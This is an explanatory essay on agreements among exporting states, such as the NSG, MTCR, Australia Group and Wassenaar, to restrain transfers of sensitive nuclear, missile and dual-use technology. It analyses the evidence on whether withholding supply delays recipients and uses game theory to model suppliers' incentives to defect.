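# Agreements among competing exporters to restrain sensitive technology transfers

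## What supplier restraint agreements are and which ones exist

A supplier restraint agreement is an understanding among competing exporters to delay, limit or attach safeguards to transfers of a sensitive technology. The technology may be equipment, material, software or know-how. It counts as sensitive if it helps a recipient acquire a dangerous capability sooner, such as a nuclear weapon or a long-range missile. Governments have run such agreements since about 1950, and five of the six best known still operate. Governments make these agreements because when one supplier refuses a sale alone, a competitor may make the sale instead.

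That happened with drones in the Middle East. In 2015 Jordan asked the United States for the Predator XP, a surveillance drone that the Stimson Center says its owner cannot arm. The Obama administration refused, for reasons the Middle East Institute calls unspecified. China was selling armed drones in the region, and around 2016 Jordan bought its missile-carrying CH-4, which The National Interest's *You Get What You Pay for with China's CH-4 Drones* compares to the American MQ-1 Predator. Jordan ended up with a more dangerous aircraft than it had first requested. It may also have ended up with a lower-quality one. An analyst in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019) judged the Chinese models less capable than the American ones, and Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale in June 2019. But the American refusal could have kept armed drones out of Jordan only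 if China had also refused. The United Arab Emirates also turned to China after an American refusal, and Washington then relaxed its own export restrictions, partly in response, according to another analyst in RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019).

In what follows, a supplier is the state or company that can provide the technology, and a recipient is the one that seeks it.

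### Sanctions, treaties and cartels

A trade sanction targets one state or buyer and tries to change its behaviour. Export controls under a restraint agreement traditionally apply to every recipient and aim to stop a technology from spreading. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, drew this distinction in June 2026 while warning that governments were weakening it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, and China has used controls on critical minerals to respond to American tariffs and to punish Japan for statements about Taiwan. The distinction was never perfectly clean, as CoCom shows. This was the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports during the Cold War. Like the later agreements, it had a common list and competing sellers, but it also had a named adversary, the Communist bloc. Its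 successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, says on its *About Us* page that it "is not directed against any state or group of states".

An arms control treaty binds the states that might hold or use a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for instance, forbids its parties to possess chemical weapons. The Australia Group, an earlier restraint agreement in the same field, concerns what its members' firms sell to others. It grew out of a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the investigation revealed that several western states had been sources of the chemicals and equipment. All the group's members now belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but joining the group creates no further legal obligations, according to the Australia Group's *Introduction*.

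Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes international inspection a condition for exporting nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not define that equipment, so fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the words covered. The Zangger Committee is a restraint agreement that sets out the details needed to apply a treaty.

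The most awkward comparison is with a cartel, because in both cases rival sellers meet in private and agree to forgo some sales. But a cartel holds back supply to raise its members' profits. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) states that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications. The Zangger Committee's *History* says the committee's founders wanted common conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition". If every seller demands the same inspections, none can win a contract by demanding fewer.

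These accounts come from the suppliers themselves, and states outside the groups have long been more critical. China has introduced three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in the UN General Assembly, and Brockmann notes that developing states used them to renew their criticism of the regimes. In the suppliers' favor, the rules also apply to trade between members. Membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for example, does not entitle a state to another member's technology. India and Mexico, which once suspected the groups of blocking their access to advanced technology, also later sought and gained membership in one or more of them. Members may still sometimes have commercial motives for supporting particular controls.

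### How an agreement restrains a sale

Most such agreements rely on a control list, an agreed list of items that need an export licence, which is a government's permission for a particular export. Some listed items have no use outside weapons or nuclear plants. Many others are dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help to make or operate weapons. Typical examples in the 1970s were jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The decision whether to license a dual-use item depends heavily on the end use, meaning what the recipient will do with it, and on who the end user is.

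The NSG learned how much dual-use items matter when one NPT party ran a secret weapons programme despite the export controls then in force. Much of that effort went into buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed ones. The group adopted a second list, for dual-use items, in 1992.

An agreement can delay a recipient's access to technology, and CoCom is the clearest case. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the NATO countries relied from the early 1950s on better technology to offset their adversaries' strength, a strategy that committed them to controlling goods with both commercial and military uses. Delaying the Soviet Union's access to good computers was useful even if the controls could not prevent it. CoCom's members therefore kept reviewing their list, and by the late 1970s most changes updated technical descriptions to keep pace with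 progress.

It can also limit what suppliers sell. MTCR members may never export production facilities for the largest category of missiles and drones, which is the only absolute ban in the regime's guidelines. Exports of the missiles and drones themselves face a strong presumption of denial, meaning that governments approve them only on rare occasions. CoCom also limited quantities, keeping a separate list of goods that members could sell only up to a set number or value.

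Restraint can also mean letting a sale go ahead under safeguards, the conditions and inspections that keep a transferred item in its declared use. In August 1979 Switzerland and Argentina made an agreement for the Swiss firm Sulzer Brothers to supply a plant at Arroyito to make heavy water, which reactors running on natural uranium need. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of the Argentine Republic and the International Atomic Energy Agency* placed safeguards on that plant from 14 October 1981, giving international inspectors the right to check it. Nuclear suppliers call their main control list the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for such safeguards.

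### The six main agreements

The table gives membership as the groups or their officials publish it. The Zangger Committee (on its *Members* page), the NSG, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement each list their participants by name. Australia's foreign minister gave the Australia Group figure in July 2025 in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025).

| Agreement | Dates | Technology | Membership | Decision rule |
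|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950 to 31 March 1994 | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods bound for Communist states | 17 states at its end | Unanimity |
| Zangger Committee | Met from 1971; published its understandings in 1974 | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | 39 states | Consensus |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975; first guidelines published in 1978 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states | Consensus |
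| Australia Group | June 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons precursors, agents, equipment and related technology | 42 states and the European Union | Consensus |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and related items able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 states | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies | 42 states | Consensus |

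The two nuclear bodies overlap. The Zangger Committee interprets one clause of the NPT. The major suppliers formed the NSG after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the group adopted the committee's trigger list and added its own conditions.

The United States belongs to all five surviving groups, and Russia to all except the Australia Group. China belongs only to the Zangger Committee and the NSG. It applied to the other three in the 2000s, but the applications stalled. MTCR members turned China down because they worried that Chinese entities were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. China was therefore outside the MTCR when it undercut the United States as a supplier of drones to Jordan, though it had pledged in 2004 to follow the regime's guidelines voluntarily.

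The groups admit members by consensus, just as they set policy, so any member can veto an applicant. Italy alone blocked India's entry to the MTCR in October 2015, and India joined the following year. A government can also follow a group's guidelines without being a member. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as doing so.

### From common promise to national licence

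None of the six is a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom had ever had a written understanding. CoCom's start date is also uncertain. The chapter says it began work on 1 January 1950, while a declassified CIA history puts its first meeting in February. The later groups publish their guidelines and lists, but their members' commitments remain political. The MTCR has no compliance or verification provisions for the regime as a whole, and members raise questions about each other's conduct bilaterally.

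These agreements get their legal force from each member's own export law. In the 1970s, for example, the Zangger Committee's members exchanged notes in which each government declared that it would apply the committee's understandings through its domestic export legislation, which customs officers and courts could enforce. Most of them then sent identical letters to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and other international instruments also oblige states to regulate this trade, but each state decides the content of its own controls.

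Some countries take time to convert the list into national law. Where a schedule to the law reproduces the list, a newly added item stays uncontrolled until the government amends the schedule. Other laws refer to the list as it currently stands, so a new entry takes effect immediately. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* gives Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, as an example of the quicker method. The European Union bases its common export control rules on the regimes' lists, so the listed controls apply in all its member states at once.

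Suppose a chemical firm in an Australia Group country receives a foreign order for one of the 89 weapons precursors that all participants control, according to the Australia Group's *Activities*. The firm applies to its own government for a licence, naming the buyer and the chemical's intended use. Officials assess the application against the factors in the group's guidelines, a deliberately open-ended list, and check whether another member has already refused a similar sale. Members report their refusals to one another in denial notices, and the Australia Group, like the NSG and the MTCR, has a no-undercut rule. Under the NSG's version, a government does not approve such a transfer until it has consulted the government that issued the denial notice.

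The firm's own government then decides whether to grant the licence. If it refuses, it sends out its own denial notice. A firm that ships without a licence faces penalties under national law. The Australia Group's *Membership* criteria require every participant to have such penalties and be willing to enforce them. Even if the chemical were not on the list, the firm might still need a licence under a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or is told of one by its government.

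The other members do not vote at any point in this sequence, whereas under CoCom they did. An American company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to the Soviet Union in the 1970s applied for an exception, and the request went first to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade. A working group from the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, advised by the CIA, then considered the machine's specifications, the proposed end use and end user, and whether the buyer could get an equivalent from outside CoCom. If the departments disagreed, the case went to more senior officials. An application that the US government supported then went to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where every member government had to agree.

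The surviving groups leave final decisions to the exporting state, which has considerable room to interpret the common rules. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would reinterpret the MTCR's rules so that American firms could sell drones more easily. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Washington made the change unilaterally and that one of its stated aims was to make American drones more competitive abroad.

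## Testing whether withholding supply would delay a recipient

Jordan's drone purchase shows how a refusal fails when another supplier is ready to sell. Before negotiating, governments therefore need to estimate how much longer the recipient would take to acquire the technology if every supplier refused, and how much of that delay would remain if one of them sold anyway.

### What suppliers need to know first

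Any count of suppliers has to include those that would stay outside the agreement. Foreign availability is the recipient's ability to get an equivalent item from one of them. An outside offer defeats the agreement only if the item does roughly the same job and the recipient can get enough of it soon enough. Governments can easily underestimate the number of outside suppliers. In the 1940s the United States secretly tried to gain control of all the world's exploitable uranium. According to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, it gave up when the plan proved politically unrealistic and uranium turned up in many more places than previously known.

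A substitute can also be a different technology. In the 1950s the United States refused to help Britain build a plant for uranium enrichment, the process that concentrates the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The refusal delayed the plant, which Britain had to build on its own, so British designers used plutonium instead in the hydrogen bomb they tested in 1957.

The delay also depends on how much the recipient needs hands-on know-how. Drawings are easy to copy, but engineers learn much of what they need from failures that a supplier's staff can help them avoid. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. The Soviet Union used captured German and Austrian scientists after the Second World War, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports estimates that the German contribution sped up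 the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years. Such know-how is hard for a recipient to replace, but it's also hard to control, because people take it with them when they leave. Several of those scientists went home in 1956, and within about a year their knowledge of the Soviet centrifuge had reached three more countries.

The delay also depends on how quickly the recipient could build the technology itself. France asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant at the end of 1954, but American objections ended the talks early the next year. After failing to find European partners, France started building alone in 1960 and brought the plant into operation between 1964 and 1967. It took roughly a decade to get from request to operation, although negotiations and politics took up some of that time.

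A long gap after a refusal doesn't always mean the refusal worked. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a German firm, and the American occupation authorities blocked the sale, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents. Brazil had no centrifuge programme of its own until 1979. But the German machines had so little capacity that they would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a weapon. The refusal therefore can't account for most of those 25 years.

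Finally, suppliers should decide what they want a delay to achieve. CoCom's members wanted to keep a military lead, and any delay served that purpose. When the aim is to give diplomacy a chance, the value of a delay depends on whether diplomacy is likely to work. Pressure helped to end the weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on the United States for their security, but it didn't end Pakistan's or Iran's. Five extra years would probably have been worth more with Taiwan and South Korea than with Pakistan and Iran.

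### What outside help has been worth to nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons offer the best evidence on these questions, because some states received help and others did not. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, compared them using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 (5,901 country-years). He counted a country as receiving sensitive nuclear assistance if another state helped it design or build a weapon, supplied it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Twelve countries received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine that acquired nuclear weapons in the period.

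Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, he found that assistance raised that risk by 711 percent, making it about eight times as high. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent. When he matched aided states with similar unaided ones, the increase exceeded 1,200 percent.

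These figures are much less precise than they look. The standard error on the 711 percent estimate implies a range from roughly two to 28 times the baseline risk. The result holds if China, Israel or Pakistan alone is dropped, but it loses statistical significance if any two of them are, because that leaves only one aided country that got the bomb. Kroenig's case studies present Egypt as a state that failed for lack of substantial foreign help, but his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French reprocessing assistance in 1980. The study supports the view that help matters, but a hazard ratio doesn't measure how many years a refusal would delay a recipient.

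Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, was far more pessimistic about withholding supply. He studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that has become the usual means of enriching uranium, and argued that nearly all states could now build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. He drew on the histories of 21 programmes, an analysis of what the machine requires, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*).

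In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski, Kemp reports that 14 of the 20 countries that obtained centrifuges developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Unaided programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic machine ready for mass production. The early American and British teams had at most 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Australia's team of three to six people was the slowest, taking almost six years.

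This does not prove that restraint is useless. The 25 months cover only the development of the machine, and a state still has to build and run a plant and then make a weapon. The 14 successes are a share of the countries that obtained centrifuges, which leaves out any that tried and failed. Many of the early developers, such as Japan, France and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies. "Without foreign assistance" means only that these countries had no supplier. Almost all the later programmes started from detailed reports on the Soviet design that the United States published between 1958 and 1960. Washington then tried to classify centrifuge work around the world, but it could not withdraw what it had already released.

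An American assessment from the 1960s falls between Kroenig's and Kemp's views. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the government contractor Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from others with more experience to build it faster. On that view, refusing help would delay the country but not stop it.

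### Where the studies conflict

Kroenig and Kemp disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp thinks technology was a real barrier until it gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Kroenig's three successful recipients all first received help between 1958 and 1974. Israel's help concerned plutonium, and China's included an older type of enrichment plant that needed far more industry than centrifuges do. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp concedes controls still help constrain advanced centrifuges and non-centrifuge routes to the bomb. Both also emphasize a state's own capabilities. In Kroenig's model, passing a threshold of industrial capacity raised the risk of acquisition about thirtyfold, much more than foreign assistance did.

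They do disagree about Pakistan. Kroenig counts it as a state whose imports were decisive, and points to the bomb design, enriched uranium and technicians that China provided. Kemp thinks the centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in 1975 probably slowed Pakistan down, because the plans were incomplete and the machine was too difficult for a beginner. Both could be right, since stolen drawings and resident Chinese technicians are very different kinds of help. Kemp judges that only South Africa and Iraq received foreign centrifuge help good enough to save them time, in both cases from experienced German engineers. Kroenig counts neither case, because he recorded only help from states.

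Selection effects could account for part of Kroenig's result. If suppliers help countries that are already close to success, those countries will get the bomb more often even if the help made no difference. Kroenig's companion article, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), found that states are more likely to help countries with which they share an enemy. A state with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to want the bomb. The drop from 711 to 338 percent when he compares only states with weapons programmes fits this explanation, because aided states were more likely to be seeking the bomb in the first place. Matching adjusts for differences that Kroenig could measure, such as income and rivalries, but his variables don't include how far a programme had already advanced.

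Selection probably isn't the full explanation, though. Nine of the twelve recipients had no nuclear weapons by 2000, so suppliers weren't helping only the countries likely to build them. Israel had little more than a small research reactor in 1958, before France built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. It's hard to believe that it would have been as quick alone.

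The evidence on ordinary civilian cooperation is weaker. Fuhrmann (*Spreading Temptation*, 2009) found that even apparently innocuous help, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research and power reactors, makes states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. Kroenig tested whether a country had ever received help in building a reactor and found the opposite relationship, which was statistically significant in some versions of his model. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian technology. The two measures differ, since Fuhrmann's also includes training.

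Selection could bias these results in either direction. A government that quietly wants a weapons option has reason to seek training, while one with no such plans can accept a reactor under inspection without giving anything up. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers' strategic interests explained them much better than non-proliferation norms did. Because two careful researchers found effects in opposite directions, the case for withholding reactors is considerably weaker than the case for withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants.

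Kemp also argues that restraint can make a programme harder to detect. American intelligence got a disproportionate share of what it knew about Libya's programme from the country's dealings with Khan's network, because Khan was under surveillance. If suppliers close off such purchases, a determined state may work alone, giving other governments fewer chances to discover its programme.

### The Condor II missile

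Supporters of supplier restraint can cite Argentina's Condor II missile programme with the most confidence, because it depended heavily on foreign firms and then ended. After its defeat in the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina wanted a missile that could carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the islands from the mainland. It partnered with Egypt and Iraq. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington, reports that Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed expertise, including French, German and Italian companies that worked on guidance.

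The MTCR began in 1987 with France, West Germany and Italy among its members. The United States pressed European firms to withdraw and in 1988 charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born engineer, with conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt left the project in 1989. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, told Washington in 1990 that the programme had stopped, and his government publicly announced its end in May 1991. At that point the missile's guidance still had major faults. NTI and the Los Angeles Times (1993) both say the missile never flew, although one Argentine press account described a test in March 1989.

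The guidance faults are the best evidence that withholding supply delayed Argentina. It had bought guidance technology abroad and still had not solved its guidance problems when access became harder. But NTI says only that the MTCR should "in theory" have broken up the network. Argentina was still shipping missile frames to Egypt in 1989, two years after the regime began, and had built five prototypes by 1990. Owen Sirrs, a historian whom NTI cites, credits the indictment of Helmy and his associates with breaking up the network. The indictment enforced American law against particular smugglers, which a country can do without any agreement among suppliers.

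The project was also running out of money. NTI dates Iraq's withdrawal to 1989, when the end of its war with Iran and a fall in oil prices had strained its finances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Programs* dates it to 1988 and adds that Iraq's own missile programme was flourishing. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that Argentina would have had to spend at least $6.6 billion to continue without its partners. Inflation there had reached 40 percent a month in 1989, and the country was $2.2 billion behind on its foreign debt payments.

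The United States made ending the programme even more attractive. During a visit in September 1989, Menem was told that Argentina risked losing American credits and funding if it continued the programme. As his government dismantled it, the United States agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. Argentina's relations with Brazil, the rival that had helped to motivate the missile programme, were also improving.

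Withheld supply may have kept the Condor unfinished for long enough that Argentina's finances and politics could end it. A richer or more frightened government might have continued. There is also little evidence about the effect on Iraq, which lost the Condor but still had missiles of its own. Worldwide, the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* calls the number of states with missiles above the regime's limits surprisingly small. That is encouraging for the MTCR, but many of the abandoned programmes may also have ended because of a mixture of withheld supply, finances and politics.

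### How much delay survives imperfect restraint

The expected delay from withholding supply shrinks as the number of potential suppliers grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would need 12 years to build a weapon alone and 5 years with foreign help. If every supplier refuses, they delay the weapon by 7 years. Now suppose that each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of selling, and that a single early sale gives the state all the help it needs. The chance that no one sells is then 0.9 raised to the power of the number of suppliers, and the expected delay is 7 years times that chance.

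| Suppliers | Chance that none sells | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 73% | 5.1 years |
| 7 | 48% | 3.3 years |
| 15 | 21% | 1.4 years |

With 15 suppliers, each 90 percent reliable, the expected delay is 1.4 years, about a fifth of the 7 years the agreement would achieve if no supplier sold. These expected delays are averages, and the recipient actually faces either the full 7 years or no delay at all. With seven suppliers, the odds of each are roughly even. The calculations also suggest that reducing each supplier's chance of selling is worth negotiating over. If an agreement among 15 suppliers halved that chance to 5 percent, the expected delay would rise to 3.2 years, nearly as long as with seven suppliers at the original 10 percent.

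Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it changes the expected delay a lot. Allies who share intelligence and consult each other tend to make the same decision. In the extreme case, where either all of them sell or none does, the chance of no sale stays at 90 percent and the expected delay is 6.3 years however many suppliers there are. But one supplier's refusal can also make another more likely to sell, because the order may become more valuable to those still willing. If exactly one supplier sold whenever any did, the individual chances would add up. Seven suppliers would then give a 70 percent chance of a sale and an expected delay of 2.1 years, and with ten or more suppliers someone would always sell. So if each of 15 suppliers has a 10 percent chance of selling, the expected delay could be anywhere from zero to 6.3 years.

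Some suppliers are also more likely to sell than others. In Kroenig's list of sensitive assistance, France, China and Pakistan account for 11 of the 14 supplier-recipient pairs. An agreement without those three would have done little good, however many other states joined. When restraint fails, recipients can also become suppliers. China received Soviet help from 1958 and was supplying Pakistan by 1981, and Pakistan began supplying others in 1987.

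A single sale probably doesn't give a recipient everything it needs for a complicated technology. The recipient may need a plant from one supplier, a design from another and engineers from a third, in which case an agreement among only some suppliers can still slow it down. A supplier that refuses to sell for four years and then does so has also delayed the recipient by some of that time.

### Signs that restraint is not working

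The clearest sign that withholding supply would not delay a recipient is an equivalent offer from outside the agreement. For years the United States was the only supplier of enrichment services to Western Europe, and it kept the technology secret. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union broke that monopoly with a contract to supply France. The United States then offered to help build a multinational plant in Europe with the technology it had been withholding. The Europeans, who were making good progress on their own plants, were very sceptical of the offer, and the United States eventually abandoned it.

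Domestic production is another sign that withholding supply would not delay a recipient, if it can match the withheld item in quality and quantity. A prototype isn't enough, as the Condor shows. Governments may also fail to detect domestic production. Kemp notes that the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States learned of the Soviet centrifuges only some 34 years later, after the Soviet collapse. When suppliers do see domestic production, they should ask whether their own refusals encouraged it. In 1973, the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because it feared a shortage, which gave its customers another reason to want their own plants. Selling the product can sometimes delay the spread of the technology better than refusing everything. In the 1950s, the United States offered cheap enriched uranium, which discouraged six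 European countries from building a joint plant.

Prices are useful evidence where buyers pay commercial rates. If restraint makes an item scarce, a recipient should have to pay more, wait longer or accept something worse. If none of this happens after suppliers start refusing, another supplier is probably filling the orders. This test fails when a supplier has political reasons to be generous. Kroenig notes that states have often received sensitive nuclear technology at little or no cost. He gives the example of the Soviet Union, which "loaned" China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

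## Working out what each supplier gains by defecting

Even when joint refusal would delay a recipient by years, each supplier may do better by making the sale. A supplier that has agreed not to make such sales defects if it makes one, openly or secretly. The temptation to defect depends on how much the supplier would earn, how much it fears the recipient, and how quickly its rivals would find out and respond.

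In a simple game with illustrative payoffs, two suppliers, A and B, each decide whether to sell an enrichment plant to the same recipient. If both refuse, the recipient goes without, and each supplier values that at 6 points. If only one sells, it earns 10 points from the contract and the other gets neither money nor security. If both offer to sell, they compete until the contract is worth 4 points, or an average of 2 each.

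| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 6 each | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A sells** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Suppose they decide only once. If B refuses, A gets 10 by selling and 6 by refusing. If B sells, A gets 2 by selling and 0 by refusing. So A does better by selling, whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Both sell and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because a supplier that has promised to refuse still gains 4 points by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

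### Repeated sales and hidden breaches

Suppliers usually face each other again, over another recipient or a newer version of the technology. A supplier that sells today may therefore lose the benefit of its rival's restraint later. Whether this risk deters the supplier depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. A government has a low discount factor if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

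Suppose each supplier refuses until the other sells, and from then on sells in every round. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with a strategy of this kind for cartels. With d as the discount factor, A's choices are worth:

- refusing in every round: 6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d)
- selling now: 10 + 2d + 2d² + … = 10 + 2d/(1 − d)

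Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that refusing is at least as good when 6 ≥ 10 − 8d, so the condition for restraint is

d ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

By defecting, A gains 4 points once and then loses 4 in every later round. It refrains if it gives the next round at least half the weight of this one.

That assumes B responds in the next round. If the breach stays hidden for three rounds, A collects 10 points three times before the payoff drops to 2. The cube of the discount factor must then be at least 0.5, which raises the minimum discount factor to about 0.79.

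Suppose a government makes one such decision a year and gives next year's payoff 90 percent of the weight of this year's. It will refuse to sell if its rivals would respond to a breach within six years, but not if they would take seven. If it gives next year's payoff only 75 percent of the weight, it will refuse only if they would respond within two years.

Enough patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each supplier expects the other to sell, both will sell, however patient they are. Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach, because suppliers that expect its terms to last have more reason to hold out for better ones.

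### Changing one assumption at a time

The condition uses the same ratio whatever the payoffs. The numerator is the gain from selling alone minus the value of joint restraint, and the denominator is the gain from selling alone minus the payoff when everyone sells. The table applies the condition to five changes, each made separately to the original game.

| Change | Joint restraint | Selling alone | Everyone sells | Discount factor needed if rivals respond next round | If the breach stays hidden for three rounds |
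|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Ten suppliers | 6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| A supplier with half the security stake | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| An outsider with an even chance of selling | 3 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| A buyer who adds oil or an alliance worth 6 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| A supplier that needs exports | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Adding suppliers makes restraint slightly easier in this game. Ten suppliers can all enjoy the same security, so each still values joint restraint at 6, while a ten-way contest for the contract leaves each with almost nothing. In a cartel, adding firms makes restraint harder because they have to divide the profit. Ten firms that split a monopoly profit of 10 get 1 each, and if the alternative is a price war that leaves them nothing, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep to the agreement.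 More suppliers hurt a restraint agreement mainly because every member needs a high enough discount factor and because a sale takes longer to trace when more suppliers could have made it. If ten suppliers need six rounds to identify the seller, the required discount factor rises to 0.86.

Unequal security stakes weaken an agreement much more. A supplier that values keeping the technology from the recipient at 3 instead of 6 needs a discount factor of 0.88 to keep refusing. One that values it below 2 would rather see everyone sell, so it won't refuse however patient it is. Kroenig uses such differences to explain why suppliers tend to help recipients with whom they share an enemy.

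An outsider with an even chance of selling halves the value of the members' restraint. It also makes defection less profitable, because a defecting member might have to compete with the outsider for the contract. On balance, the threshold rises to 0.69. Once the outsider's chance of selling reaches three in four, restraint is worth no more to the members than unrestrained competition. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, suggests that a supplier might stay outside for the profits available there and the freedom to offer buyers the terms they want.

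A buyer can also increase what a supplier gains by defecting. It might offer cheap oil or a military alliance to the only supplier willing to sell, or place a very large order. Rotemberg and Saloner, two economists who studied cartels facing changing demand, found that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. In their model, the cartel charges less at those times so that its members gain less by cheating. Suppliers could similarly allow an exceptionally large sale under safeguards when they don't expect a complete refusal to hold, though they would give up some security.

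Finally, some suppliers need exports to keep factories and design teams going. In the table, such a supplier gets 2 extra points from any sale, even one it makes in competition. French and West German nuclear firms had interests of this kind in the 1970s. The threat of a breakdown deters these suppliers less, because they would still rather sell cheaply than not sell at all. A firm close to bankruptcy will also have a low discount factor, which weakens deterrence further.

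### How far the agreements resemble cartels

The economist George Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that a cartel member who can secretly break an agreement will earn more by doing so than by keeping it, so every such agreement needs enforcement. He thought enforcement consists mostly of detection, because once rivals know about a price cut they match it and the cheater's advantage disappears.

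Stigler's arithmetic of detection suggests that agreements among suppliers of sensitive technology are hard to police. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret price cut, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and is almost certain to hear about one of 1,000. Cartels therefore hold best when they sell to many small buyers. But a supplier of enrichment plants may make only one secret sale, which is enough to do the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

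Cartel members can also infer cheating from their own sales. A firm has grounds for suspicion if it loses more regular customers than chance would explain and one rival gains them. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to deciding whether a die is unfair: losing 20 rounds out of 50 when chance predicts 15 is suspicious, and losing 400 out of 1,000 is much more so. Suppliers of sensitive technology rarely have enough sales to draw this inference. A member that has refused a buyer also expects no order from it, so a rival's sale to that buyer doesn't change the member's own orders.

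Green and Porter worked out how a cartel can survive when its members can't observe one another's output. In their model, firms watch the market price. If it falls below an agreed trigger, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. No firm cheats in the equilibrium they describe, and everyone knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms punish anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

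A restraint agreement can't safely deter defection with temporary periods of open competition, as a cartel can with price wars. A price war costs a cartel some profit, but its members can restrict output again when it ends. If suppliers sell enrichment plants for even a short period, they can't take back what the recipients have learned. Green and Porter also say that their assumptions don't fit markets with few, publicly announced transactions, and many large reactor contracts fit that description. Secret transfers do involve imperfect information, but they have no common market price for suppliers to watch.

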